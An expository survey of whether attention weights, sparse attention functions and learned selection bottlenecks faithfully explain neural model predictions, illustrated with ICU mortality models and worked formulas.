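# Whether attention weights and learned bottlenecks give faithful explanations of neural model predictions

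## Attention weights, learned bottlenecks and the meaning of a faithful explanation

Many neural networks that make predictions from long inputs, such as documents or hospital records, also indicate which parts of the input mattered. The clinical models in *Tree-of-Evidence* (Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues, 2026) use 24 hours of an intensive care unit (ICU) patient's record, divided into hourly windows. Each window holds the average, lowest and highest value of each vital sign and laboratory result from that hour, with a marker for any missing measurement. Suppose a network uses these windows to predict a 31% probability that the patient will die in hospital, and a heat map with one cell per hour shows hours 17 and 18 in dark red. A reader would naturally conclude that the network arrived at 31% because of what happened in those two hours.

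The colours often come from attention weights, which are non-negative numbers, summing to one, that the network uses to average its internal representations of the hours. They can also come from a learned bottleneck, a trained module that restricts what information about the input can reach the prediction. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights show what a network used. Bottlenecks also need checking, although they look like the safer design.

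### From hourly windows to attention weights

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced the mechanism for translating English into French. The version for classification is simpler, and Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, write it out in full. Call the windows $x_1, \dots, x_T$, with $T = 24$. An encoder turns them into one vector per hour, the hidden states:

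$$h_1, \dots, h_T = \mathrm{Enc}(x_1, \dots, x_T)$$

The encoder is often a recurrent network, which processes the hours in order and carries a running summary from each to the next. Many encoders do this in both directions, so the hidden state for hour 17 also holds information about the hours before and after it.

Next, a small scoring function $\phi$ assigns each hidden state a number, $e_t = \phi(h_t, q)$. Here $q$ is a query vector, which in question answering represents the question. One common choice of $\phi$ is the scaled dot product $h_t \cdot q / \sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the length of the vectors. Another, the additive form, passes $h_t$ and $q$ through a small neural layer. The softmax function then converts the scores into weights:

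$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \exp(e_k)}$$

With only three hours and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network uses them to average the hidden states, and an output layer with learned coefficients $\theta$ turns the average into a probability:

$$c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot c)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training fits the scoring function's parameters together with the rest of the network's, using only the outcomes and no labels for which hours are important.

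The heat map plots the $\alpha_t$. Bahdanau and colleagues drew such plots for translated sentences, and the pictures made sense. When the network produced "zone", the weight fell on "Area", although "European" and "Economic" come first in the English. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) points out that reading these plots as explanations assumes $\alpha_t$ measures the importance of the input $x_t$. But in the equations $\alpha_t$ multiplies $h_t, which blends information from many hours. A dark cell at hour 17 could reflect an event at hour 9 that the running summary carried forward.

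"Raw attention" means reading the weights directly, without correction. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, complicate this further because they compute attention in many parallel "heads" and successive layers, so there is no single $\alpha_t$ to plot. Gradient-weighted attention addresses this by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight (how fast the prediction changes as the weight changes), then combining the results across heads and layers.

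### Why clinical models adopted attention

Doctors have to justify their decisions, and *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites practising clinicians who name the lack of explanations as a key barrier to using AI. In the mid-2010s, the choice seemed to be between logistic regression, which gave a readable list of risk factors but ignored the order of events, and recurrent networks, which handled order well but were nearly impossible to read.

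Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, offered a way out. Their model goes through a patient's visits from the latest to the earliest and produces two sets of weights: a single number $\alpha_j$ for each visit $j$, and a vector $\beta_j$ that scales the separate coordinates of the visit's representation. That representation is a plain linear function of the codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures at the visit, so it contains nothing from other visits. The recurrent networks only produce the weights. This makes it possible to split the model's score (before the final squeeze into a probability) exactly into one term for each code $k$ at each visit:

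$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j \, W(\beta_j \odot w_k) \, x_{j,k}$$

Here $x_{j,k}$ is the input value, $w_k$ the learned vector for code $k$, $W$ the output coefficients, and $\odot$ coordinate-wise multiplication. The attention weight is only one factor. If the product of the other factors is near zero, a visit with a large $\alpha_j$ contributes almost nothing, and if it is negative, the visit lowers the predicted risk. Even in the model that did most to associate attention with transparency in medicine, the published explanation of a code's importance used more than the attention weight. The formula also treats the attention weights as fixed, although a code at one visit can change the weights on other visits.

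Choi and colleagues had strong evidence that RETAIN was accurate. They used it to predict heart failure, with data from 3,884 patients who developed the condition and 28,903 who did not. RETAIN reached an AUROC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.8705, against 0.8706 for an ordinary recurrent network and 0.7900 for logistic regression. The evidence for its explanations was much weaker, consisting of a case study of one patient with old skin complaints and recent heart trouble. RETAIN assigned small contributions to the skin codes and large ones to the heart codes, as any doctor would expect. Reversing the order of the visits lowered the predicted risk from about 25% to 9%, which shows that the model was sensitive to order but does not test whether the contributions were right.

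Much of the later clinical work uses three collections of de-identified patient records. MIMIC-III holds ICU records from one Boston hospital, including the written discharge summaries on which Jain and Wallace tested attention. MIMIC-IV, its successor from the same hospital, contains vital signs, laboratory results and diagnosis codes, which researchers can link to radiology reports, chest X-ray findings and electrocardiograms. eICU covers ICU stays at 208 American hospitals, so researchers can use it to check whether a result from Boston holds elsewhere.

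### Learned bottlenecks

Softmax never produces an exact zero, so some of each hour's hidden state reaches the output, even when its cell in the heat map is very pale. This is why people call attention a soft selection, as opposed to a hard selection, which keeps some inputs and discards the rest.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a hard selection into a text classifier. One network, the selector, chooses a mask $z$ with a zero or a one for every word. A second network, the predictor, receives only the words marked one. The two train together to minimise

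$$\| \mathrm{pred}(z, x) - y \|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t | z_t - z_{t-1} |$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises long selections, and the third penalises scattered ones, so that the selector favours phrases over isolated words. For a beer review with five stars for looks, a suitable selection is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Nnamdi and colleagues also use a separate selector and predictor for the ICU patient. Their selector scores the 24 windows and keeps the best few, and all the other hours are set to zero before the predictor runs. This is appealing because if hour 9 is removed, its readings cannot directly affect the prediction, though a selector can still pass on information through its choice of hours.

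Another form of bottleneck limits the amount of information and leaves open where it comes from. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, have an encoder produce a mean and a spread for a short vector $Z$. The network then draws $Z$ at random from that distribution and predicts from $Z$ alone. Training aims to maximise

$$I(Z, Y) - \beta \, I(Z, X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. $Z$ should reveal much about the outcome $Y$ and little about the input $X$, and $\beta$ sets the exchange rate. Nobody can compute these quantities directly for a large network, so Alemi and colleagues minimise a bound: the prediction error plus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of $Z$ for this input lies from a fixed distribution that ignores the input. If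 the two coincide for every patient, $Z$ is pure noise and nothing passes. On images of handwritten digits the error rate shot up once $\beta$ rose above roughly 0.01. At that point fewer than $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits were getting through, too few to tell ten digits apart.

To get a heat map from a noisy vector of this kind, designers have to apply the noise or the mask to individual inputs, because the vector alone does not show which hours mattered to the prediction.

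In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train a network to predict concepts that people have named in advance, such as "bone spurs" in a knee X-ray, and then to predict the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. The resulting explanations use these named concepts, whereas selectors and noisy latent vectors restrict the input without any such vocabulary.

### Scores computed after training

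Post-hoc attribution methods compute importance scores for a trained model, even one with neither attention nor a bottleneck. Four such methods recur in the experiments. Leave-one-out deletes one input at a time and records how much the prediction changes. LIME fits a small linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input and reports the coefficients. SHAP estimates Shapley values, a game-theoretic measure of each input's average effect on the output over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a straight path from a reference input (all zeros, for instance) to the real one, then multiplies each input's average gradient by the change in that input.

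None of these attribution methods can serve as a definitive standard for judging attention weights. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from their survey that no attribution method is free of assumptions. For example, to measure what a blood pressure reading contributed to a prediction, one has to choose a value to represent its absence, such as zero, the average patient's value, or a value that fits the rest of this patient's record. Different choices give different scores. They also cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

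### Faithfulness and plausibility

The doctor who agrees with the explanation in the RETAIN case study is judging whether it makes medical sense, not whether it describes the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes these two properties as plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction.

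An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would indicate a correct answer, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked. Their more worrying case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation of how the model reached it. The judge would be more suspicious of an absurd explanation.

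Human judgement and human-supplied labels therefore cannot measure faithfulness, which rules out much evidence that looks impressive. Lei and colleagues report that 96% of the words their selector chose for a beer's appearance lay in sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance, against 81% for an attention model. These figures measure agreement with annotators, and so plausibility. Even people who know the difference between plausibility and faithfulness can easily confuse them. Tutek and Šnajder first define a faithful measure as one that represents the model's true reasoning, but then make the definition concrete with words that a human reader would consider relevant.

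Jacovi and Goldberg also make two recommendations that apply directly to attention and bottlenecks. The first is to treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim about a model that needs the same testing as any post-hoc method. The second is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so it is always possible to find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to establish how far one can rely on the explanation for a particular model, task or kind of input. Most tests do this by removing parts of the input and measuring how the prediction changes, as the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores do.

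### Three questions about one red cell

Suppose hour 17 is red on the map because a doctor ordered an unscheduled blood test then. Someone looking at the map might want to know what this model used, what any good model would use, or why the patient is dying. Faithfulness concerns only what this model used.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that an explanation of a model can easily differ from an explanation of the data. The researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. They left out body mass index (BMI). Computing Shapley values in a way that breaks the correlations between features gave BMI no credit, which correctly describes the model. Preserving the correlations gave BMI credit because it carries information about the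 features the model did use. Chen and colleagues regard both methods as legitimate for different purposes. Breaking the correlations suits a rejected loan applicant, who needs to know about the bank's actual model, while preserving them suits a biologist looking for genes behind a drug response, who cares little about which of several correlated genes one model happened to pick.

Asking what any good model would use takes this further. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines a "Rashomon set" as all the models $f$ in a class whose expected error is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of a reference model's:

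$$\mathbb{E}\,L(f, Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\mathrm{ref}}, Z) + \epsilon$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $Z$ is a patient's data and outcome. The set can be large because many different models can explain a dataset equally well (*The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, 2023). Two mortality models might be equally accurate while one relies on systolic blood pressure and the other on mean blood pressure. A map that highlights systolic pressure would be faithful to the first model but not to the second. So when two training runs produce different maps, each may be faithful to its own model, but the difference means that neither should be presented as a finding about patients in general.

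Showing that a feature causes the outcome is harder still. The unscheduled blood test may predict death very well because worried doctors order tests for patients who are deteriorating, but cancelling the order would not save the patient. Training for prediction does not favour causal features over other predictive ones. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that a feature can help prediction equally well whether it causes the disease, results from it, or shares a cause with it. Koh and colleagues likewise caution that correcting their model's value for "swelling" may improve the predicted arthritis grade even if swelling in a real knee does not cause arthritis.

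Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, define the causal quantity as the change in the average outcome when someone sets a feature to a high value instead of a low one:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_i = +1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_i = -1)]$$

The "do" marks an intervention on the feature, rather than an observation that it is high. Flaxman and colleagues tested SHAP on small simulated systems whose true effects they knew, and found mismatches in both directions. A feature caused by the outcome received high importance, although changing it would not have affected the outcome. A cause of the outcome received low importance when it acted entirely through a second feature that the model could also use, because the second feature already contained all the information the model needed.

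## How sparse explanations are produced

A heat map of an ICU patient's 24 hours is easier to read when 21 of its cells are blank. Softmax weights never reach zero, so blanking out the palest cells afterwards would hide hours that the network used. To get true blanks, designers can either replace softmax with a formula whose weights can be exactly zero or delete hours from the input before the prediction. Deletion gives a stronger guarantee that the network did not use the blank hours, but it is harder to train because networks learn through small adjustments, while each hour must be either kept or deleted.

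### Attention weights that reach zero

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, keep the attention scores $e_t$ and change only the step that turns them into weights. Their function, sparsemax, returns the valid set of weights closest to the scores, where "valid" means non-negative and summing to one:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(e) = \arg\min_{p \ge 0,\ \sum_t p_t = 1} \| p - e \|^2$$

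In the solution, each weight is its score minus a shared threshold $\tau$, or zero if the difference is negative, so $\alpha_t = \max(0, e_t - \tau)$. The threshold is the number that makes the weights sum to one.

If three hours have scores of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1, softmax gives them weights of about 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13. If sparsemax kept all three hours, its threshold $\tau$ would be $(2.6 - 1)/3 \approx 0.53$. The third score is below that, so sparsemax gives the third hour a weight of exactly 0. With the other two hours, $\tau = (2.5 - 1)/2 = 0.75$, and their weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

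Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, place softmax and sparsemax at two points of one family, which they call entmax. A parameter $\gamma$ (their $\alpha$) controls how readily zeros appear:

$$\alpha_t = \max\big(0,\ (\gamma - 1)\, e_t - \tau\big)^{1/(\gamma - 1)}$$

At $\gamma = 2$ this is sparsemax, and as $\gamma$ falls towards 1 it becomes softmax. Halfway, at $\gamma = 1.5$, the three hours get weights of about 0.67, 0.32 and 0.01. With the other two scores unchanged, 1.5-entmax would drop the third hour only if its score fell below about −0.14, whereas sparsemax drops it at any score up to 0.75. The number of zeros depends on the input, so one input may have three non-zero weights and another twelve. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) calls this dynamic sparsity. *EntmaxKV* (2026) bases a method for running language models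 on the same threshold rule, under which a token contributes only if its scaled score exceeds $\tau$.

Both functions have usable gradients, which is why they can replace softmax in ordinary training. For sparsemax, with $S$ the set of hours that have non-zero weight,

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_i}{\partial e_j} = \begin{cases} 1 - 1/|S| & i = j \in S \\ -1/|S| & i \ne j, \text{ both in } S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

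Because of the zero in the last line, a patient's record supplies no direct correction to hour 9's score if the network wrongly gives that hour no weight. Peters and colleagues also point out that these derivatives do not depend on the sizes of the weights, so they are the same whether the weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or evenly split. Other members of the entmax family have derivatives that vary with the sizes of the weights.

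Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, treat sparse attention as selection built into the classifier, and argue that this favours faithfulness because the part that explains the decision also influences it. This is true of the hidden states but less clearly true of the input words. Their classifiers run a recurrent network over the text before attention, so a word with zero weight can still affect the output through its neighbours' hidden states. To exclude a word completely, it has to be deleted before the encoder runs.

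### Why a zero-one choice is hard to learn

The selector of Lei and colleagues does delete inputs, which makes it hard to train. Suppose a selector keeps an hour whenever its keep-probability exceeds 0.5, and hour 9 stands at 0.42. Raising that to 0.43 changes neither the mask nor the prediction, so the derivative of the loss is zero. At 0.5 the loss jumps, so it has no derivative there. Backpropagation, which adjusts a network's parameters by passing derivatives back through it, therefore has no useful derivative to pass to the selector.

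Lei and colleagues get round this by drawing the mask at random from the selector's probabilities. The average cost over all masks is then a smooth function of those probabilities. Computing it exactly for 24 hours would mean running the predictor on $2^{24}$ masks, about 16.8 million per patient, so they estimate its gradient from a few samples. Write $p(z \mid x)$ for the probability of mask $z$, $C(z)$ for its cost (prediction error plus the penalties on length and scatter), and $\psi$ for the selector's parameters. Then

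$$\nabla_\psi\, \mathbb{E}[C] = \sum_z C(z)\, \nabla_\psi\, p(z \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, C(z)\, \nabla_\psi \log p(z \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[ C(z)\, \nabla_\psi \log p(z \mid x) \big]$$

The middle step uses the rule that the derivative of $\log p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$. The last expression is an average, so a few sampled masks can approximate it without differentiating through the zero-one choice. This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE.

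The estimator is noisy, as an example with a single hour shows. Suppose the selector keeps the hour with probability 0.5, and the cost is 0.2 if it does and 0.5 if it doesn't. The true slope of the average cost is −0.3, so training should raise the probability. A draw that keeps the hour gives an estimate of $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, and a draw that drops it gives $-0.5/0.5 = -1.0$. These average to −0.3, but half the time the estimate has the wrong sign. If we first subtract the average cost (0.35) from both costs, both draws give −0.3, but when 24 hours share one cost, this does not remove all the noise. Lei and colleagues suggest this sort of variance reduction as an improvement, and report that their selectors made poor selections early in training before stabilizing. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*,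 found the estimator quite unstable and stopped using it.

### Smoothing the choice

Most later work keeps the random draw but makes it differentiable. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) lists this approach as a standard way to train selectors, along with score-function sampling and deterministic relaxations, which need no sampling.

L2X, the method of Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, uses the Gumbel-softmax. To pick one hour at random with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, it is enough to add a particular kind of random noise to each $\log p_t$ and take the largest total. The Gumbel-softmax replaces "take the largest" with a softmax at temperature $\eta$:

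$$C_t = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_t + G_t)/\eta\big)}{\sum_{k} \exp\big((\log p_k + G_k)/\eta\big)}, \qquad G_t = -\log(-\log u_t), \quad u_t \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1)$$

All the randomness comes from $u_t$, which does not depend on the network, so derivatives can pass through everything else. Lowering the temperature $\eta$ moves one weight towards one and the rest towards zero. If two hours' noisy totals differ by 0.5, their weights are 0.62 and 0.38 at $\eta = 1$, but 0.993 and 0.007 at $\eta = 0.1$, the value Chen, Song and colleagues used. To choose $k$ hours, L2X makes $k$ such draws and gives each hour its largest weight across them. Two draws can select the same hour, so L2X chooses at most $k$ hours. After training, L2X drops the noise and keeps the $k$ highest-scoring hours.

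L2X explains an existing model. It trains a selector to pick the inputs that carry the most information about the model's output, together with a second network that reproduces the output from those inputs. After training, an explanation takes one pass through the selector, whereas LIME and SHAP need thousands of runs of the original model. L2X's explanations may be unfaithful because the original model never runs on the selected inputs. The second network can reconstruct the prediction from the selected hours, but in a record with many correlated measurements, those may not be the hours that produced it.

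Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, wanted exact zeros during training as well. Their HardKuma distribution starts from a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from the flexible Kumaraswamy distribution, whose two shape parameters the selector sets for each word. They stretch the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then move everything below 0 to exactly 0 and everything above 1 to exactly 1. With both shape parameters at 0.5, about 16% of draws come out as exactly 0, 21% as exactly 1, and the rest in between. The chance of a zero has a closed formula, so the expected number of kept words does too:

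$$\mathbb{E}[L_0] = \sum_t \big(1 - P(z_t = 0)\big)$$

The expected $L_0$, or count of non-zero entries, is differentiable, so Bastings and colleagues can specify a selection rate, say 7% of the text, and let training adjust the penalty's strength until the selector meets it. At that rate on beer reviews, 89.8% of the words their model selected for mouthfeel were in sentences that annotators had marked for it, compared with 80.5% for their reimplementation of Lei and colleagues' model. Like Lei and colleagues' own figures, these measure plausibility.

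Mask values between 0 and 1 can be misleading. A value of 0.4 shrinks a word's vector to 40% of its length but keeps its direction, and later layers can scale it back up. A pale cell in a map of mask values therefore does not mean that the predictor received little information from that part of the input.

### The straight-through estimator

A blunter solution is to use a hard mask for the prediction and pretend, when computing derivatives, that it was soft. Let $\pi_t$ be the selector's score for hour $t$ and $m$ the mask with ones at the $k$ highest scores. The predictor receives

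$$\tilde m = m + \pi - \mathrm{sg}(\pi), \qquad m = \mathrm{TopK}(\pi)$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", leaves a value unchanged but makes the training software treat it as a constant. Numerically $\pi$ cancels out, so the predictor gets exact zeros and ones. In the derivative only the middle term counts, so $\partial L / \partial \pi_t$ takes the value of $\partial L / \partial m_t$. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, use the same trick with sampled masks in TimeX++, an explainer for time series.

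Unlike sparsemax, the straight-through estimator gives a learning signal to hours outside the selection, because $\partial L / \partial m_t$ exists even where $m_t = 0$. This signal can mislead because it measures how the loss would change if $m_t$ rose slightly from zero, while the selector can only switch $m_t$ from 0 to 1. Suppose the loss as a function of one hour's mask value is $(m - 0.3)^2$. At $m = 0$ the slope is −0.6, so training raises that hour's score until the hour enters the selection, and the loss rises from 0.09 to 0.49. The slope at $m = 1$ then pushes the hour out again. The straight-through estimator is less noisy than the score-function estimator, which is right on average, but it can be systematically wrong.

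### Sparsity from an information bottleneck

None of these techniques determines how many hours to keep. Paranjape and colleagues derive an answer from the information bottleneck, which maximizes the information kept about the outcome $Y$ minus $\beta$ times the information kept about the input $X$. They use the masked input, $Z = m \odot X$, as the bottleneck variable so that people can read it. They masked sentences, but the method works the same way for hours.

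The derivation replaces both information terms with bounds that a network can compute. For the outcome, any predictor $q$ satisfies

$$-I(Z, Y) \le \mathbb{E}[-\ln q(y \mid z)] - H(Y)$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ does not depend on the network, so lowering the ordinary prediction loss lowers this bound. For the input, any reference distribution $r(z)$ that ignores the patient satisfies

$$I(Z, X) \le \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\, \|\, r(z)\big)$$

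where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Now give hour $t$ a keep-probability $\pi_t$, which depends on the patient, and let the reference keep every hour with the same fixed probability $r$. The divergence for one hour works out as

$$\pi_t \ln \frac{\pi_t}{r} + (1 - \pi_t) \ln \frac{1 - \pi_t}{1 - r} - \pi_t \ln p(x_t)$$

The first two terms compare two weighted coins. The third is the charge for passing on the reading itself, which is larger for rarer readings. Paranjape and colleagues remove it by assuming that $\pi_t$ is uncorrelated with $\ln p(x_t)$, in which case its average is a constant, $r H(X)$. What remains is the loss they train:

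$$L = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \pi}\big[-\ln q(y \mid m \odot x)\big] + \beta \sum_t \left[ \pi_t \ln \frac{\pi_t}{r} + (1 - \pi_t) \ln \frac{1 - \pi_t}{1 - r} \right]$$

That assumption is hard to believe for intensive care. A useful selector would keep the hours with abnormal readings, which are the improbable ones, so $\pi_t$ and $\ln p(x_t)$ would be strongly related. Without the third term, the penalty limits how much the pattern of kept hours reveals about the patient, but not how much the kept readings reveal. Paranjape and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case, in which a mask of all ones is independent of the input but passes all of it. They rule it out by choosing a small $r$.

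The table compares the penalty for one hour, in nats (units of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits each), with a plain $L_0$ penalty of strength $\lambda$.

| Keep-probability $\pi_t$ | KL penalty, $r = 0.1$ | KL penalty, $r = 0.4$ | Expected $L_0$ penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.1λ |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.5λ |
| 0.9 | 1.76 | 0.55 | 0.9λ |
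| 1 | 2.30 | 0.92 | λ |

With $r = 0.1$, an hour with a selection probability of 0.9 adds 1.76 nats to the penalty, and an hour at 0.1 adds nothing. The penalty therefore pushes every hour's probability towards 0.1, and the probability moves away only if that improves the prediction. The $L_0$ penalty always pushes it towards zero. How far depends on $\lambda$, which has no direct relation to the share of hours selected, so designers set it by trial and error. Paranjape and colleagues compared their loss with a version of the $L_0$ penalty that switches off once the selection falls below a target. On the three tasks with a target of 20%, their loss selected 20 to 22% of sentences, while the $L_0$ version selected 17%, 10% and, on a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, only 4%.

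The KL penalty also discourages certainty. At $r = 0.1$, keeping two of 24 hours and dropping the other 22, all with certainty, gives a penalty of $2 \times 2.30 + 22 \times 0.105 \approx 6.9$ nats. Perfect knowledge of a yes-or-no outcome can reduce prediction loss by at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats on average. So with $\beta = 1$, the value Paranjape and colleagues used, the lowest loss would leave most keep-probabilities near $r$, with room to raise perhaps one hour's to 0.5. This does less damage than it might, because at test time they use the keep-probabilities only to rank the sentences, and keep the top share $r$ as the explanation.

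Paranjape and colleagues tuned $r$ and suggest estimating it from how much text human annotators mark. When they learned $r$ during training without restoring the $r H(X)$ term, the selector kept 96 to 98% of the input. When they restored the term and set $H(X)$ by hand, it kept 45% of the sentences in film reviews and 14% in a fact-checking task. Zheng and colleagues set $r = 0.5$ by default for TimeX++'s attributions. At this value, the penalty is the same for keeping and dropping input, so it does not favour short explanations.

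A fixed budget $k$, as in L2X, avoids these questions by selecting the same number of hours for every patient. This suits comparisons between methods but works poorly for a ward where one patient has a single crisis and another declines slowly all day. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes a common compromise, a penalty that keeps the selected share of the input near a preset level and includes a term for coherence.

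Some recent clinical work trains a different objective from the one it states. In *TEFM*, Hou, Sha and colleagues (2026) predict deaths in MIMIC-III with a language model that receives compressed codes instead of the full record. They state the same trade-off between prediction and a KL penalty towards a sparse prior, but explain that they cannot optimise it because every candidate mask would need a fresh encoding and another run of the language model. Instead, they train a soft mask with a penalty on its total size, tuning it to a small network that imitates the language model's predictions, and then keep only the mask's top entries.

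*Attending via both Fine-tuning and Compressing* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applies a bottleneck to attention. Its method, variational attention (VAT), compresses attention's weighted average into a noisy vector and predicts from that vector alone. Training alternates between the encoder and the attention weights, and the compression penalty applies only when the weights are being trained. The weights come from an ordinary softmax, so they never reach zero and no word is removed. The penalty limits the total information leaving the average, which doesn't guarantee that any particular word was excluded. Deleting the five words with the highest VAT weights from film reviews lowered the accuracy of a separate classifier without attention by 6.1 points, compared with 5.3 for standard attention. This suggests that VAT picks more informative words, but it doesn't show whether the VAT model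 itself relied on them.

### Masks fitted to one patient

Everything so far trains a selector on many records. It is also possible to take a finished model and search for a mask for a single record. Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar introduced the best-known version for time series, Dynamask, in 2021. Its mask has one entry $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1 for each hour $t$ and measurement $i$, so it can pick out blood pressure at hour 17 and leave the temperature at the same hour blank. Where the mask is low, Dynamask fades the reading towards a substitute $\bar x_{t,i}$, such as the average of that measurement over nearby hours:

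$$\tilde x_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\, x_{t,i} + (1 - m_{t,i})\, \bar x_{t,i}$$

Gradient descent then adjusts the mask, with the model $f$ frozen, to minimise

$$\mathrm{err}\big(f(\tilde x), f(x)\big) + \lambda_a \big\| \mathrm{sort}(m) - s_a \big\|^2 + \lambda_c \sum_{t,i} \big| m_{t+1,i} - m_{t,i} \big|$$

The first term keeps the prediction close to the original. In the second, $s_a$ is a list of zeros followed by ones, where a chosen share $a$ of the entries are ones. Comparing the sorted mask with $s_a$ pushes the mask's entries towards zero or one and fixes how many end up at one. Running the search for several values of $a$ shows the smallest share that preserves the prediction within a given tolerance.

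The model itself runs on the masked record, so the explanation does not rely on a second model that imitates it, and the model's accuracy does not change. However, each patient requires a new optimisation, and a record with faded stretches may be unlike anything in the training data, which is Zheng and colleagues' main complaint about such methods. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) also explains existing models, using a stretched distribution much like HardKuma. It reverses Bastings and colleagues' optimisation problem by minimising the number of kept inputs subject to a limit on how much the model's performance may suffer.

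The last term in Dynamask's loss is a smoothness penalty, which suits vital signs because a real deterioration usually lasts several hours. Lei and colleagues used the same idea to favour phrases. The penalty can also mark hours that did not affect the prediction, so a solid band on the map partly reflects the designer's expectation of what clinical events look like. In their beer-review experiments, Lei and colleagues penalised each switch between keeping and dropping twice as heavily as each kept word. With those weights, keeping only hours 9 and 11 adds 10 units to the loss (two hours and four switches), while keeping hours 9, 10 and 11 adds 7 (three hours and two switches). Filling the gap lowers the loss even if hour 10 contributes nothing to the prediction, and the same holds for gaps of up to three hours.

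Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, found that strengthening this kind of penalty in text models soon led the selector to keep either everything or nothing. They build the smoothness into the mask instead. Their model outputs a weight and a width for each word, and the width controls how far the weight spreads to neighbouring words.

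### What sparsity costs in accuracy

Sparse attention has caused very little loss of accuracy. Martins and Astudillo tested it on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and sparsemax reached 82.20% accuracy against 82.08% for softmax. Peters and colleagues reported no loss from entmax attention, but their models trained on large datasets to produce inflected word forms fell from 93.15% to 90.98% accuracy when sparsemax replaced softmax in the attention alone. Making the output layer sparse too nearly closed the gap.

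Deleting words has been more expensive. Treviso and Martins trained the main alternatives side by side on sentiment and news-topic classification (accuracy in per cent):

| Model | SST | IMDB | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 86.16 | 91.79 | 96.28 | 75.80 |
| 1.5-entmax attention | 86.11 | 91.72 | 96.30 | 75.72 |
| Sparsemax attention | 86.27 | 91.52 | 96.37 | 75.72 |
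| Zero-one selector (Lei and colleagues' design) | 81.99 | 86.99 | 95.68 | 70.12 |
| HardKuma selector | 84.13 | 91.06 | 96.38 | 74.36 |
| Word counts only | 82.54 | 88.96 | 95.62 | 68.78 |

On SST and IMDB, the zero-one selector did worse than a linear model that ignores word order. HardKuma recovered most of the lost performance. Since both models predict from selected words, this suggests that the zero-one selector's noisy training was a large part of the problem.

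How much performance a selector loses also depends on how much of the input is noise. Lei and colleagues tested theirs on finding similar questions in a forum for Ubuntu users, where the body of a question is often long and rambling. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when the similar questions rank near the top. The selector scored 54.6 using 11.6% of the words, slightly better than the 53.0 from the full body. By contrast, Paranjape and colleagues found that F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) on film reviews fell from 91.0 with the full text to 84.0 with their bottleneck, and to 78.6 and 81.8 with the $L_0$ penalties. A model trained and tested on only the passages that annotators had marked reached 97.0, so short inputs were enough for the task and the selector was failing to find them.

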